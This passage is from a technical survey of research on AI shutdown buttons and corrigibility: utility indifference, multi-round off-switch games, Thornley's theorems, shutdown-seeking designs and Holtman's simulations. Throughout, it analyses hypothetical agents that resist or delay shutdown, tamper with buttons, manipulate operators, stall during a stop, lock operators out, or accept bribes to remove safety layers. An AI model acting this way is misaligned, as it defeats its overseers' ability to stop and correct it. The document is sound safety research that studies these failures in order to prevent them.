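- **A simple form of utility indifference.** The AI receives whatever it would have expected to earn by carrying on from the button state. Once there, it doesn't mind a shutdown, but the payment gives it no reason to go there. If the detour loses 0.01, the AI passes the button and the human can stop it. If the detour gains 0.01, perhaps because the AI can reuse the button's parts, it goes around.

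Designers could instead set the AI's reward for being shut down equal to what it would receive by avoiding shutdown altogether. The AI would then be indifferent between the two, which leaves its choice undefined. If the human broke every tie, the AI would have to defer to the human whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and it would lose most of its autonomy.

Carey concludes that a shutdown button should depend on as little of the AI's code as possible. The ideal is a small module that programmers can verify, that overrides everything else, and that the AI has a slight incentive to keep.

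If stopping takes more than one step, the override must last as long as the stop does. In a variation that is not in the paper, a shutdown order puts the AI in a winding-down state for one step, from which it can still reach the risky option. The faulty AI obeys at the button state because its code forces it to, then resumes its plan. With the same strategy, the human's expected utility falls from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.5.

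### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt make no assumption about how the agent reasons and define good shutdown behaviour by its results. The agent makes a decision, the human may request a shutdown, and the agent then decides how to respond. Three conditions together guarantee the human an expected utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests a shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
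- **Vigilance:** the human requests a shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Whenever a shutdown would be better, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent carries it out. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well, on average, as if the agent always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

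If the human isn't vigilant, an obedient agent could deceive them into never requesting a shutdown. An obedient agent that isn't cautious could make itself so indispensable that a shutdown would be a disaster, and then even a vigilant human might not request one. The conditions still allow some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good.

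Designers could maximise any reward subject to these three conditions and keep the guarantee. But vigilance and caution both refer to what the human really values. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, designers who could specify those values would have much less need for a shutdown button.

The same proof shows how much a stop interval weakens the guarantee. After a request, the human gets the utility of the whole stop, including whatever the agent does before it halts, rather than the utility of an immediate shutdown. If the interval makes a stop worse by h on average, and the human requests one with probability p, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0 to −p × h, and obedience does not limit h. With p = 10% and h = 6, the minimum is −0.6.

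### Equipment that matters only during a shutdown

Carey and Everitt repeat a warning from Soares and colleagues that an agent with utility indifference need not preserve equipment that it uses only during a shutdown. For example, the agent has no incentive to keep a brake that matters only after a press, so it might sell the brake for scrap. The same reasoning underlies Theorem 6.

An alternative called causal indifference avoids this. The agent maximises

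E[U_N | do(no request)] + E[U_S | do(request)]

As with the earlier counterfactual fixes, the agent gains nothing by influencing the human's decision. But it has to do well in both cases, so it keeps the brake if it would fail to shut down without it and U_S penalises that failure heavily enough.

Causal indifference can also give the agent a reason to prepare for a *fast* stop, although Carey and Everitt don't consider this. If U_S subtracts 1 per step, the slow conveyor system from the discussion of utility indifference scores 10.01 − 100 = −89.99 and the fast one scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent installs the fast one. An agent with a compensation term installs the slow one. The earlier result that no payment can combine indifference with preparation doesn't apply, because this agent receives no compensation and instead plans as if it couldn't affect the chance of a press. But the preparation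 depends on U_S counting steps. Carey and Everitt's U_S penalises only a failure to shut down, so with it the agent would choose the slow system for its extra 0.01.

Neither kind of indifference ensures vigilance. In one example, the agent can earn a small reward by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request a shutdown that they want. Agents with either kind of indifference manipulate the operator and then faithfully obey, which gives the human an expected utility of −1/4.

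### Five utilities with separate weights

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the off-switch game to many rounds. It starts with a "no-go" proposition about agents that maximise a single reward. The proposition assumes that being off yields 0 forever, that the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any real one, and that some catastrophic states yield a positive reward by mistake. Under these assumptions, the agent resists shutdown whenever carrying on has a positive value, tampers with its reward whenever it can, and in some environments seeks out the catastrophe. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata in every such environment.

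The proposed agent has five utilities:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals.
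5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The ranking in earlier sections is, strictly speaking, a weighted sum with large enough gaps between the weights. If B = 1 and any impact incurs the full penalty, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Acting without asking loses the agent 14 on deference and gains it at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 on truthfulness, impact and the task. The agent therefore always waits, since waiting scores at least 1 higher.

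A weighted sum is still a single number, so separating the utilities is not enough to avoid the no-go proposition. The agent is safer because its reward includes deference and honesty, and because the later theorems assume a fixed limit on the reward in each round, which rules out the tampering action.

Each round of the multi-round game has the same moves as the off-switch game. When either player chooses OFF, which switches the agent off, the game goes straight to an off state and stays there. Nayebi's definition of multi-round corrigibility requires this, but the rules of the game already ensure it, so every possible agent meets the requirement. The other requirements do restrict the agent. It must not interfere with the switch or be expected to reduce human control, and any agents it creates must meet the same standard.

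A meter between 0 and 1 tracks how much control people have lost. Designers can penalise a late shutdown by multiplying the value of being off by 1 minus the meter. The penalty depends on how much control is lost before someone chooses OFF, not on the time spent stopping afterwards. It works only if being off has a positive value. If being off is worth −1, losing half the control raises that value to −0.5.

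### Checking the error bound

A real agent would have to learn these utilities and would make mistakes. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety failure is at most Cε, where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, and C is smaller when the safety margins are larger. With the weights above, C is about 2.3, so an error of 0.01 allows at most a 2.3% chance of failure. For T rounds the bound is

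P(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

with larger values of ε and C that also depend on γ. The last factor grows quickly because discounting makes later rounds count for little, so even a small error in the total reward can hide a serious failure in a late round. At γ = 0.05, this factor is 21 for two rounds and 168,421 for five.

The bound also holds only for very small γ. Each of the three safety margins must exceed ε₀ = 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward in one round. The second, third and fourth weights must therefore exceed ε₀, and the first must exceed 2ε₀, so M is more than 5ε₀. Substituting this into the formula for ε₀ gives 10γ / (1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/11. The paper gets a best-case limit of 1/3 because it raises the fourth weight without counting the increase in the three weights that must stay above it.

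At γ = 1/11, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so the agent barely plans ahead. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range. Clipping can't help once γ reaches 1/2, because a safety margin is a difference between two rewards in that range, so it shrinks as the range does.

The paper's other two multi-round results are also weak. The guarantee of net benefit requires the agent's worst expected task utility to be at least B, the highest value that utility can have. Even then, the guaranteed benefit is 0, and only if the agent makes no errors. The bound on lost control allows at least a 95% chance of losing nearly all control within ten rounds. The single-round theorem is therefore much more useful than its multi-round extension. If the stop takes three more rounds, the bound on failure grows by a factor of more than 1,300.

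### Choosing whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer around an agent that is already trained. At each step, the trained agent proposes an action. The control layer chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or switch the agent off for good only if the choices are "ask" and "oversee". The human can't override "play", which represents situations where people can't intervene in time.

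Their main theorem covers games in which a single function measures what either player gains by changing its own policy. It also assumes that being asked is, if anything, a burden on the human. Under these assumptions, if the agent benefits from switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the switch does not make the human worse off.

Giving the two players the same reward is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but it makes the conclusion trivial. If their rewards differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ). At κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 40, not far below the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in one of the paper's simulations. In another version, where oversight always means shutdown, the theorem requires that the human value the proposed action at least as much as the agent does. It therefore doesn't cover agents that overrate their own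 plans, which are the ones people most need to stop.

Overman and Bayati describe their game as a generalisation of the off-switch game but don't work out the reduction. The reduction requires a single round, oversight that always means shutdown, no interaction costs, and a human who alone knows the action's value. "Ask" then corresponds to waiting and "play" to acting without asking. The agent and the human choose simultaneously, but this makes no difference because the human's choice matters only if the agent asks. In the storeroom example, Δ is 4, as before. However, the agent can't switch itself off, so the match is exact only if the agent expects the action to do at least as much good as harm.

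Overman and Bayati prove that with a shared reward, a safe equilibrium exists whenever safe behaviour is possible. But "always play, always trust" is also an equilibrium, however dangerous the agent is. If the human never oversees, asking only lowers the shared reward, and if the agent never asks, overseeing only lowers it too. Players who learn independently could get stuck in this equilibrium.

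This didn't happen in their experiments. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on scenarios such as giving party guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked about 99% of the time at risky points and 4% of the time at safe ones. However, they had prompted both models to be careful with risky actions, and both were already careful about 85% of the time at the start of training.

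### What the four models leave out

| Model | Who or what brings about the halt? | Reward during the stop interval | What can the agent learn there? | Can it change the interval's length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | The agent, or code that overrides it | Only the payment for the shutdown action | Nothing | No, but it can avoid button states |
| Carey and Everitt | The agent's decision, or the human directly | Not separate from the final outcome | Only what it observes before its one decision to obey | The model has no variable for length |
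| *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* | Either player choosing OFF | None, only a fixed value per round once off | Nothing | No |
| Overman and Bayati | The human, if the agent asks | None | Nothing | No, but it can avoid a stop by not asking |

Three of the models assume that a stop command leads directly to the off state, whatever the agent would do next. Carey and Everitt allow the agent to disobey, but they also assume that it cannot act between deciding to obey and shutting down. If the agent can act for several steps after OFF, these assumptions fail, and the guarantees no longer cover what happens before the shutdown.

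### Stopping states, permitted actions and a limit

To represent a longer stop, a model needs three additions. None of the four papers includes them, so the following is a derived extension.

A button press should lead to a *stopping state* instead of the off state. This lets designers set different rewards and rules for an agent that is shutting down.

Second, each stopping state needs a list of *permitted actions*, such as lowering a load, saving a file or cancelling queued commands. The list should exclude starting new agents and returning to the task, because otherwise Carey's faulty AI can escape the winding-down state. In the Oversight Game, the list would also have to exclude "play", which would let the agent run its next action with no possibility of an override.

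Third, the model needs a *limit*, K, on the number of consecutive stopping states. A countdown could start at K and fall by 1 at each step, whatever the agent does, with the agent off when the countdown reaches 0. The latency L is then at most K. Without a limit, Nayebi's agent would have a reason to stall. Its deference utility is +1 whenever it waits for approval and, if we apply the formula literally, 0 once it is off. With a weight of 7 on this utility, each request to approve another clean-up step would add 7 to the agent's total, while the task utility can vary by only 2.

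Something outside the agent has to run the countdown, because otherwise the agent could ignore the press. A limit on the countdown also makes the stop easier to test. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave, but testers can simulate a fixed number of steps. They would need a stricter standard than the one in the paper's proof, under which an agent counts as safe if its estimated failure rate is below 25%.

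An external countdown will also stop an agent that isn't ready. If a crane needs three steps to lower its load and K is 2, the load falls. Even before any press, the agent must therefore stay in states from which the permitted actions can bring it to a safe halt within K steps. Nayebi's switch-access utility could enforce this if "the switch works" meant that a press now would lead to such a halt. With K = 10, installing the slow, 100-step conveyor would reduce the chance of a safe halt from 1 to 0. The agent would lose 5 to gain 0.01, so it would choose the fast conveyor. But the utility penalises changes in either direction, so an agent that already had the slow conveyor would also lose 5 by replacing it with the fast one. To avoid this, the designers would have to penalise only decreases.

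## Theorems about agents that prefer, or do not prefer, to be shut down

Each model so far describes a particular design for an agent. Thornley proves three theorems about what any agent will do about its shutdown button if its preferences meet a few weak conditions. Designers who want to be sure that an agent will leave its button alone need an agent that violates at least one of these conditions.

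### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley's agent has preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible futures. In a *shutdown-influencing state*, it has three actions. *Leave* keeps the button under human control, *Prevent* makes a press less likely, and *Cause* makes a press more likely, for instance because the agent pushes the button itself. At the next step, either the button has been pressed and the agent is off, or the agent carries on. The three actions change only the probabilities of these two results.

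By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the future without a press reliably chooses Prevent, and one that prefers the future with a press reliably chooses Cause. The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead and takes its own later choices into account.
3. It doesn't care, in itself, whether it tried to manipulate the button.
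4. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X to a higher chance of Y.

In the proof, conditions 3 and 4 imply that how good the future is, with or without a press, doesn't depend on which action led to it. The only relevant difference between actions is therefore how likely they make a press, and condition 6 determines which action the agent chooses.

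This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the press. The Second Theorem shows why such agents are rare. It adds the assumption of *completeness*, which means that an agent that prefers neither of two lotteries is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate this. Someone who can't choose between two holidays, and still can't after one of them becomes €10 cheaper, has what philosophers call a preferential gap. A complete agent has no such gaps, so if it prefers neither of two options, any small improvement to one makes it prefer that one.

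Suppose an agent finds facts for its owner and prefers more facts to fewer. It could find 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 pairs are ties. In the other 30 or more pairs, the agent has a preference about whether its run ends early.

The Third Theorem covers agents that must give up something to cause or prevent the button press. It assumes that the agent is at least slightly patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now for more later and sometimes refuses the reverse trade. If the agent likes a run that continues at least as much as one that a press cuts short, its patience implies that there is a third run, with less now and more later, that it prefers to the first. By transitivity, it also prefers this third run to the one cut short, so it gives up something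 now to prevent the press. If it instead prefers the run cut short, a mirror-image argument shows that it gives up something now to cause the press.

### What the agent will pay

In Thornley's example, the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It therefore gives up the 50 facts if doing so prevents a button press that would stop it from finding the 101.

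Suppose the agent in this example maximises its total number of facts, and the chance of a press before the second step is 90%. If it works during the first step, it finds 50 facts and expects 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 more later, for a total of 60.1. If it instead spends the first step tampering with the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it expects 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 facts. It therefore tampers, and it would do so whenever tampering reduced the chance of a press by more than 50 / 101, or about 50 percentage points.

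With a discount factor below about 0.62, the agent in this example would leave the button alone and get on with its work. But it would also refuse to give up 50 facts now for 80 a step later, and few owners would have much use for an agent that impatient. Thornley concludes that designers can't rely on the losses from tampering to deter a useful agent.

### Each step of a slow stop is a new choice

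The model assumes that the agent shuts down immediately after a press, but the proof of the First Theorem also works if a press starts a stop interval, as long as the three actions affect only the odds of a press. The "future with a press" then includes whatever the agent does and earns before it halts.

The interval between the button press and the halt is itself a problem because it gives the agent more occasions to interfere, up to ten if the interval lasts ten steps. Suppose that at each step after the press, the agent can delay the halt, leave it alone or hasten it, and that this changes only the chance of halting at the next step. This is a shutdown-influencing state with "halt" in place of "press". By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers running for another step to halting now will delay the halt. This extension is not in Thornley's paper.

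This matters most for buttons that only request a shutdown. Thornley says such a button changes little, because designers need only add a first training step that teaches the agent to prefer shutting down when it receives the signal. That is right if the agent makes only one decision after the press, but if it makes several, whether it is right depends on which preference the agent learns.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.6 per step for sorting boxes, with a discount factor of 0.9, and training has made halting after the signal worth 10. Halting at once is worth 10, sorting for one more step first is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, and never halting is worth 6, so the robot halts at once. Whenever the reward per step is constant, a robot that prefers halting to never halting also prefers halting now to halting later, so Thornley's remark holds.

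It fails when a reward arrives all at once. Suppose the robot is three steps from finishing a machine, receives a reward of 5 on completion, and can earn nothing from further work. Finishing first and then halting is worth 0.9³ × (5 + 10) ≈ 10.9, which is more than the 10 for halting immediately. Never halting is worth only about 3.6. The robot has learned to prefer shutting down to staying on, but it still delays shutdown by three steps. Its training would have to include choices between halting sooner and halting later, as well as choices between halting and refusing.

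The payoff of 10 also exceeds the 6 that the sorting robot's work is worth, so the robot has an incentive to cause the signal, as it would with any payoff set too high. Carey and Everitt note that even an agent willing to shut down may be unable to do so fully, for instance after creating other agents that don't obey.

### What a request changes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something foul but still drop it when told. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that this request changes two things.

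A shutdown request can change the agent's preference by changing what it believes, because the request is a credible sign that carrying on could end very badly. Suppose the fact-finder expects 101 more facts and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth 101 − 10 = 91. If a request raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth 101 − 500 = −399, and the agent now prefers to be off, as it would at any chance above about 1%.

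Thorstad points out that the off-switch game works in the same way. His argument therefore shares that game's weakness, which is that new evidence during a slow stop can give the agent a reason to resume. The argument is also weak for routine stops that carry no warning, such as a software upgrade. The second weakness doesn't trouble Thorstad, because he is concerned with stops that avert an existential catastrophe.

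The request also changes the history that the agent's preferences are about. Once someone has made a request, an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between leaving its button alone and disabling it, so it violates condition 3. This is more robust over several steps, since no later evidence can change the fact that somebody asked.

Whether the agent stops still depends on how it counts disobedience. Suppose its work earns 5 per step, six steps remain, and ignoring a shutdown request incurs a single penalty of 20. The agent carries on, because the 30 it can earn exceeds the penalty. After the first step it has already incurred the penalty, so it has no reason to stop later, even at the last step. If each step of disobedience instead incurs a penalty of 6, the agent stops at once, however many steps remain, because the penalty for each step exceeds what it earns.

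Defenders of the theorem can reply that some agents will be badly confused about what people want, or won't care. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the conclusion but wants an argument that agents will be like this. Building an agent that always does what people want is difficult, but that doesn't establish that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Another possible reply draws on Thornley's reasons for doubting that developers can train an agent to be averse to manipulating the button. An agent punished for blocking the button may learn to avoid only that method, and might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion may also be too weak to restrain the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity. Thorstad answers that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to ignore shutdown requests.

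Thorstad seems right that the First Theorem can't show by itself that shutdown is hard to secure. But Thornley's worry about generality gets stronger when shutdown takes time, because stalling is harder to recognise than blocking a button. An agent can stall by saving files, checking them and asking for confirmation, all of which it may also do when shutting down properly.

### Agents that don't care when the press comes

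*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent whose preferences violate completeness. The agent can prefer one run to another of the same length, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward function for training such preferences in simulated agents and language models.

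In practice, an agent is never certain how long it will run, so each of its actions leaves some chance of every possible run length. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between run lengths won't give up anything to shift probability between them. Similarly, someone with no preference between ice-cream flavours won't pay a dollar to bias a wheel that picks the flavour.

Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip, then has a 90% chance of being shut down immediately and a 10% chance of making two more first. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the two later ones. The expected totals are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for allowing and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximises the expected total resists. Thornley's agent compares the options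 separately for each length of time it might run. If shutdown comes early, it makes one paperclip by allowing and none by resisting. If shutdown comes late, it makes three by allowing and two by resisting. Allowing gives more paperclips in both cases, so Thornley's agent allows shutdown.

How this design treats a delayed halt depends on what "length" measures. Thornley usually means the time until shutdown, but he says designers can define shutdown as the moment the agent receives the signal. The two definitions agree when the halt is immediate but produce very different agents when it is delayed, as the following extension of his proposal shows.

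If a trajectory's length is measured up to the moment the agent halts, the agent won't give up anything to halt later or sooner. This works with a button that halts the agent directly, but if the button only requests a halt, the agent won't obey. Suppose its halt routine takes one step, during which it makes no paperclips. Whenever it eventually halts, it will have made more paperclips if it spent that step working, so it works. Thornley states a general version of this as a counterpart to his main result: such agents don't seek shutdown when they would have to give something up to do so. Designers can't train this agent to prefer halting now to halting later, because that would be a preference between trajectories of different lengths. They would have to make it value running the halt routine itself.

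If a run's length is counted only up to the signal, the extra first step in training is possible, because runs that differ only after the signal have the same length. But the design then offers no protection during the stop interval. Suppose the signal comes at step 3, and the agent can either halt at once with 2 paperclips or continue for five more steps and finish with 7. The two runs have the same length, so the agent can prefer the one with 7 and delay shutdown after letting people press the button.

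The second definition has an advantage over utility indifference because it gives the agent a reason to prepare. If each step of winding down counts as −1, the slow conveyor system scores 0.01 more than the fast one if no signal comes and about 99 less if one does. In the full version of Thornley's proposal, the agent adds up these differences without weighting them by how likely each length is, so it installs the fast system.

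### The price of not caring

Thorstad objects that an agent of this kind performs badly whenever a longer run would be better. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent steps on a button, which adds three more steps and puts more coins within reach. An ordinary learner steps on the button, but Thornley's agent, after ideal training, picks each length half the time, no matter how many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that they will be better off not having paid, whether or not they go to jail.

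Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character wants $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have your windshield smashed. Thornley's agent has no such preference for a longer run, so its reasoning contains no mistake. This answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but its owner still gets fewer coins.

Thornley's own example of recklessness shows how large the loss can be. An agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. The chance that people shut it down before it can earn a further $100 is 99% if it steals and 1% if it works honestly, so honest work has an expected value of $100 and theft $3. The agent steals anyway, because whether it is shut down early or late, it ends up with $1 more if it stole. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to count theft as a loss.

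He can also limit the objection by pointing out that not every breakdown is a shutdown. Suppose a litter-collecting robot can cross a busy road now or wait a step. If it crosses now, it has a 50% chance of collecting 4 units and a 50% chance of being disabled by a car and collecting none. If it waits, it collects 3. The car sends no shutdown signal, so the runs have the same length, and the robot waits because 3 units is more than the expected 2 from crossing now. The agent can therefore still protect itself from accidents. However, this reply works only if length is measured up to the shutdown signal, and that definition lets the agent stall after a press.

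### Agents whose goal is to be off

The opposite design accepts the First Theorem and makes the agent prefer that its shutdown button be pressed. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from such an agent, people would put obstacles between it and its button, then remove the obstacles once it had finished its tasks.

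They claim three benefits, including that shutdown is easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. They also argue that obstacles to reaching the button can act as tripwires. For example, developers worried about hacking can lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code, so that an agent that learns to hack uses this skill to switch itself off.

The remaining benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it may keep counting them and making spares, using up more and more resources. An agent that has shut down can't do anything further. They argue that an agent that seeks shutdown also can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, because any agent that is thinking knows it isn't off.

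The standard objection to an agent that prefers to be shut down, from Soares and colleagues, is that it will manipulate or frighten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can survive this failure, because the agent ends up off and they can try again with a better environment. They suggest improving on this with a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave. The operators cut the agent's computing power until it is almost off and has too little left to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown.

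An example based on their idea, though not taken from their paper, shows how slow a shutdown must be to deter misbehaviour. Suppose the agent values being shut down at 1 when it halts, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Doing the assigned work gets it switched off after ten steps, which is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Producing disturbing images gets it switched off after two, which is worth 0.81. If misbehaviour instead starts a slow shutdown at step two, the agent does better by working when that shutdown takes more than eight steps. Slow shutdown would not deter an agent that wants to be off eventually but doesn't mind when.

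The deterrent also conflicts with another of Goldstein and Robinson's replies. They note in a footnote that if people catch an agent trying to disempower humanity, they can always let it shut down immediately. Most operators surely would, but if dangerous behaviour gets the agent shut down faster than annoying behaviour does, the agent has a reason to be dangerous.

### Safety valves

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that an AI with any worrying capability could escape it and reach a simple, fast shutdown button just outside. The AI therefore does its work unless it can escape the inner sandbox, in which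 case it shuts itself down.

Conitzer gives an informal proof that people following this plan would never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that:

- for every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to leave the inner sandbox;
- people test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that AI leaves the sandbox and presses the button immediately;
- people then stop building stronger ones.

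The paper calls these assumptions strong and offers them mainly to show what could go wrong.

Timing could undermine the third one. Conitzer worries that an AI able to shut itself down might delay doing so while it makes major changes in the world to ensure that the shutdown can't fail. It might also create other AI systems to make sure that it was really gone. An AI with a habit of completing every objective might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. Conitzer therefore wants an AI that shuts down "gracefully and quickly", but acknowledges that this is hard to specify.

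Even a shutdown that goes as planned can come at a bad time. If the AI needs years to escape, people may depend on it by then. Conitzer suggests escape puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves.

### After the press, before the halt

The simplest shutdown-seeking agent hurries to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes such a design, by Martin and colleagues, in which every reward is negative except in the off state, where it is 0. Like the crane robot with a large penalty per step, this agent drops its load to save time unless the damage would lower its total reward more than the delay would.

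*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) warns that an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown, such as winding down carefully, may stay on to keep collecting the reward. If each wind-down step earns 1 and halting is worth 8, then at a discount factor of 0.9 winding down forever is worth 10, so the agent never halts.

A slow shutdown also makes Conitzer's worry about preparation more serious. Suppose the shutdown has a probability q of failing permanently, and one step of preparation halves that probability. If shutdown is immediate, the agent has to prepare before it presses the button, which delays its goal by a step. At a discount factor of 0.9, preparing is worth 0.9 × (1 − q/2) and pressing at once is worth 1 − q, so the agent prepares only if q is above about 18%. For a more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is 0.2%, so Conitzer's third assumption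 fails for even a slightly unreliable button.

If the shutdown comes ten steps after the press, the agent can press first and prepare while it waits. Preparing no longer delays the shutdown, so it is worthwhile for any q above zero. Ten steps of preparation would cut a 1% chance of failure to about 0.001%. The most likely cause of failure may be an operator cancelling the shutdown, in which case preparing means locking the operators out.

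This calculation extends the published proposals, but it relies on premises found in both papers. Goldstein and Robinson say that entrenchment would have to come before a successful shutdown attempt. During a slow stop, the attempt has not yet succeeded, and by their argument the agent knows this at every step. Conitzer argues that the button must actually shut the AI down, since otherwise the AI may gather resources to make sure that the press has registered, or press the button repeatedly. A slow button does not meet this requirement until the stop interval ends.

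Designers could avoid this by halting the agent as soon as the button is pressed and leaving the clean-up to something else, such as a simple controller that lowers the crane's load. The agent would then stop immediately, although the machinery would take longer. This works for a crane, but not for a job that only the agent can leave in a safe state.

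## Simulated agents that can advance, delay or disable a stop

The theorems so far describe agents that plan perfectly or learn forever. Simulations put a particular agent in a small artificial world, where researchers can watch what it does about its stop button. Most published simulations let the agent change whether or when a stop comes, but hardly any let it act once the stop has begun.

### Lobbying in a car factory

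Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, do nothing, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity for lobbying. People are turning against petrol cars, and unless the agent interferes, they press a button at the end of step 6 to stop petrol production. A petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. The press therefore changes the agent's rewards instead of switching the agent off.

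The agent has an exact copy of the world's rules and doesn't learn. It searches every possible future for the highest reward, with a discount factor of 0.9. Holtman varied the agent's lobbying power, the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the button press.

With no lobbying power, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the other 19. With a lobbying power of 0.1, it lobbies once, in step 6, and the button press happens after step 7. By lobbying, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and gains another step of petrol production. That step is worth 10 more than a step of electric production, or 9 more after discounting. With a power of 0.8, the agent delays the press until the end of the last step, and with 1.5 or more the press never happens.

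A more powerful agent can also lobby less often. At a power of 0.8 the agent lobbies in almost every step, but at 5 it needs to lobby only once every five steps. Operators who judged the agent by how often it lobbied would trust the more powerful one more.

Holtman then fixed the power at 0.6 and varied the reward for an electric car built after the press. When the reward is below 2, the agent lobbies for a later press. At exactly 2 it doesn't lobby, because it earns the same reward for a car before and after the press. At 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press, which comes after step 5, and at 3 it starts lobbying in the first step. Soares and colleagues proved that a fixed payoff has this problem in general. The designers would have to set the right value before starting the agent, because if people chose it at the time of the press, the agent could lobby them about the value instead.

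### What the corrigibility layer fixes

Holtman's corrigibility layer compensates the agent for the press by an amount calculated at the moment it happens. After step 6, another 19 steps of petrol production would have been worth about 173 in discounted reward, and 19 steps of electric production are worth about 86.5, so the agent receives the difference of about 86.5. In simulations with lobbying powers from 0.2 to 5, the agent with this layer never lobbied, and the press always came after step 6.

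The layer doesn't remove an incentive that comes from the task itself. In another test, the agent could press or disable the button in step 3, and doing so multiplied that step's car production by some factor. At a factor of 0.99 it left the button alone, and at 1.01 it either pressed or disabled it. Ten petrol cars are worth 20, so a gain of 0.2 was enough to make the agent act. Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it always uses resources the agent could have spent on its task.

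He considers a silently disabled button more dangerous than an unwanted press, and suggests a design that makes disabling especially hard. An operations centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that allow it to continue using its normal reward, and the agent's software treats missing messages as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the signature or steal the centre's key, because blocking the messages would cause a press.

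This design has a built-in delay, which Holtman doesn't discuss. If the centre sends a message every ten steps and decides to stop the agent just after sending one, almost ten steps pass before the agent fails to receive the next one. More frequent messages would shorten the delay, but a brief network fault would then be more likely to stop the agent by accident.

An agent with the layer can also be bribed to disable it. Holtman added a character that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied like an agent that had never had the layer. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it accepted only when the offer reached 5,006 cars.

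Because the agent searches every future, these runs show exactly which incentives the rewards create in this simulated world. They don't test whether an agent that learns from experience would discover lobbying, or what the layer would do if the agent's predictions were wrong.

### A one-step delay in the factory

One of Holtman's tests includes a delay after the press. The agent can build a second petrol line, run by a subagent that obeys a stop signal one step after the main agent sends it. Without the corrigibility layer, the main agent sends the signal just before the press, so the second line stops in time. With the layer, it sends the signal only after the press, and the second line builds ten more petrol cars, for a reward of −20.

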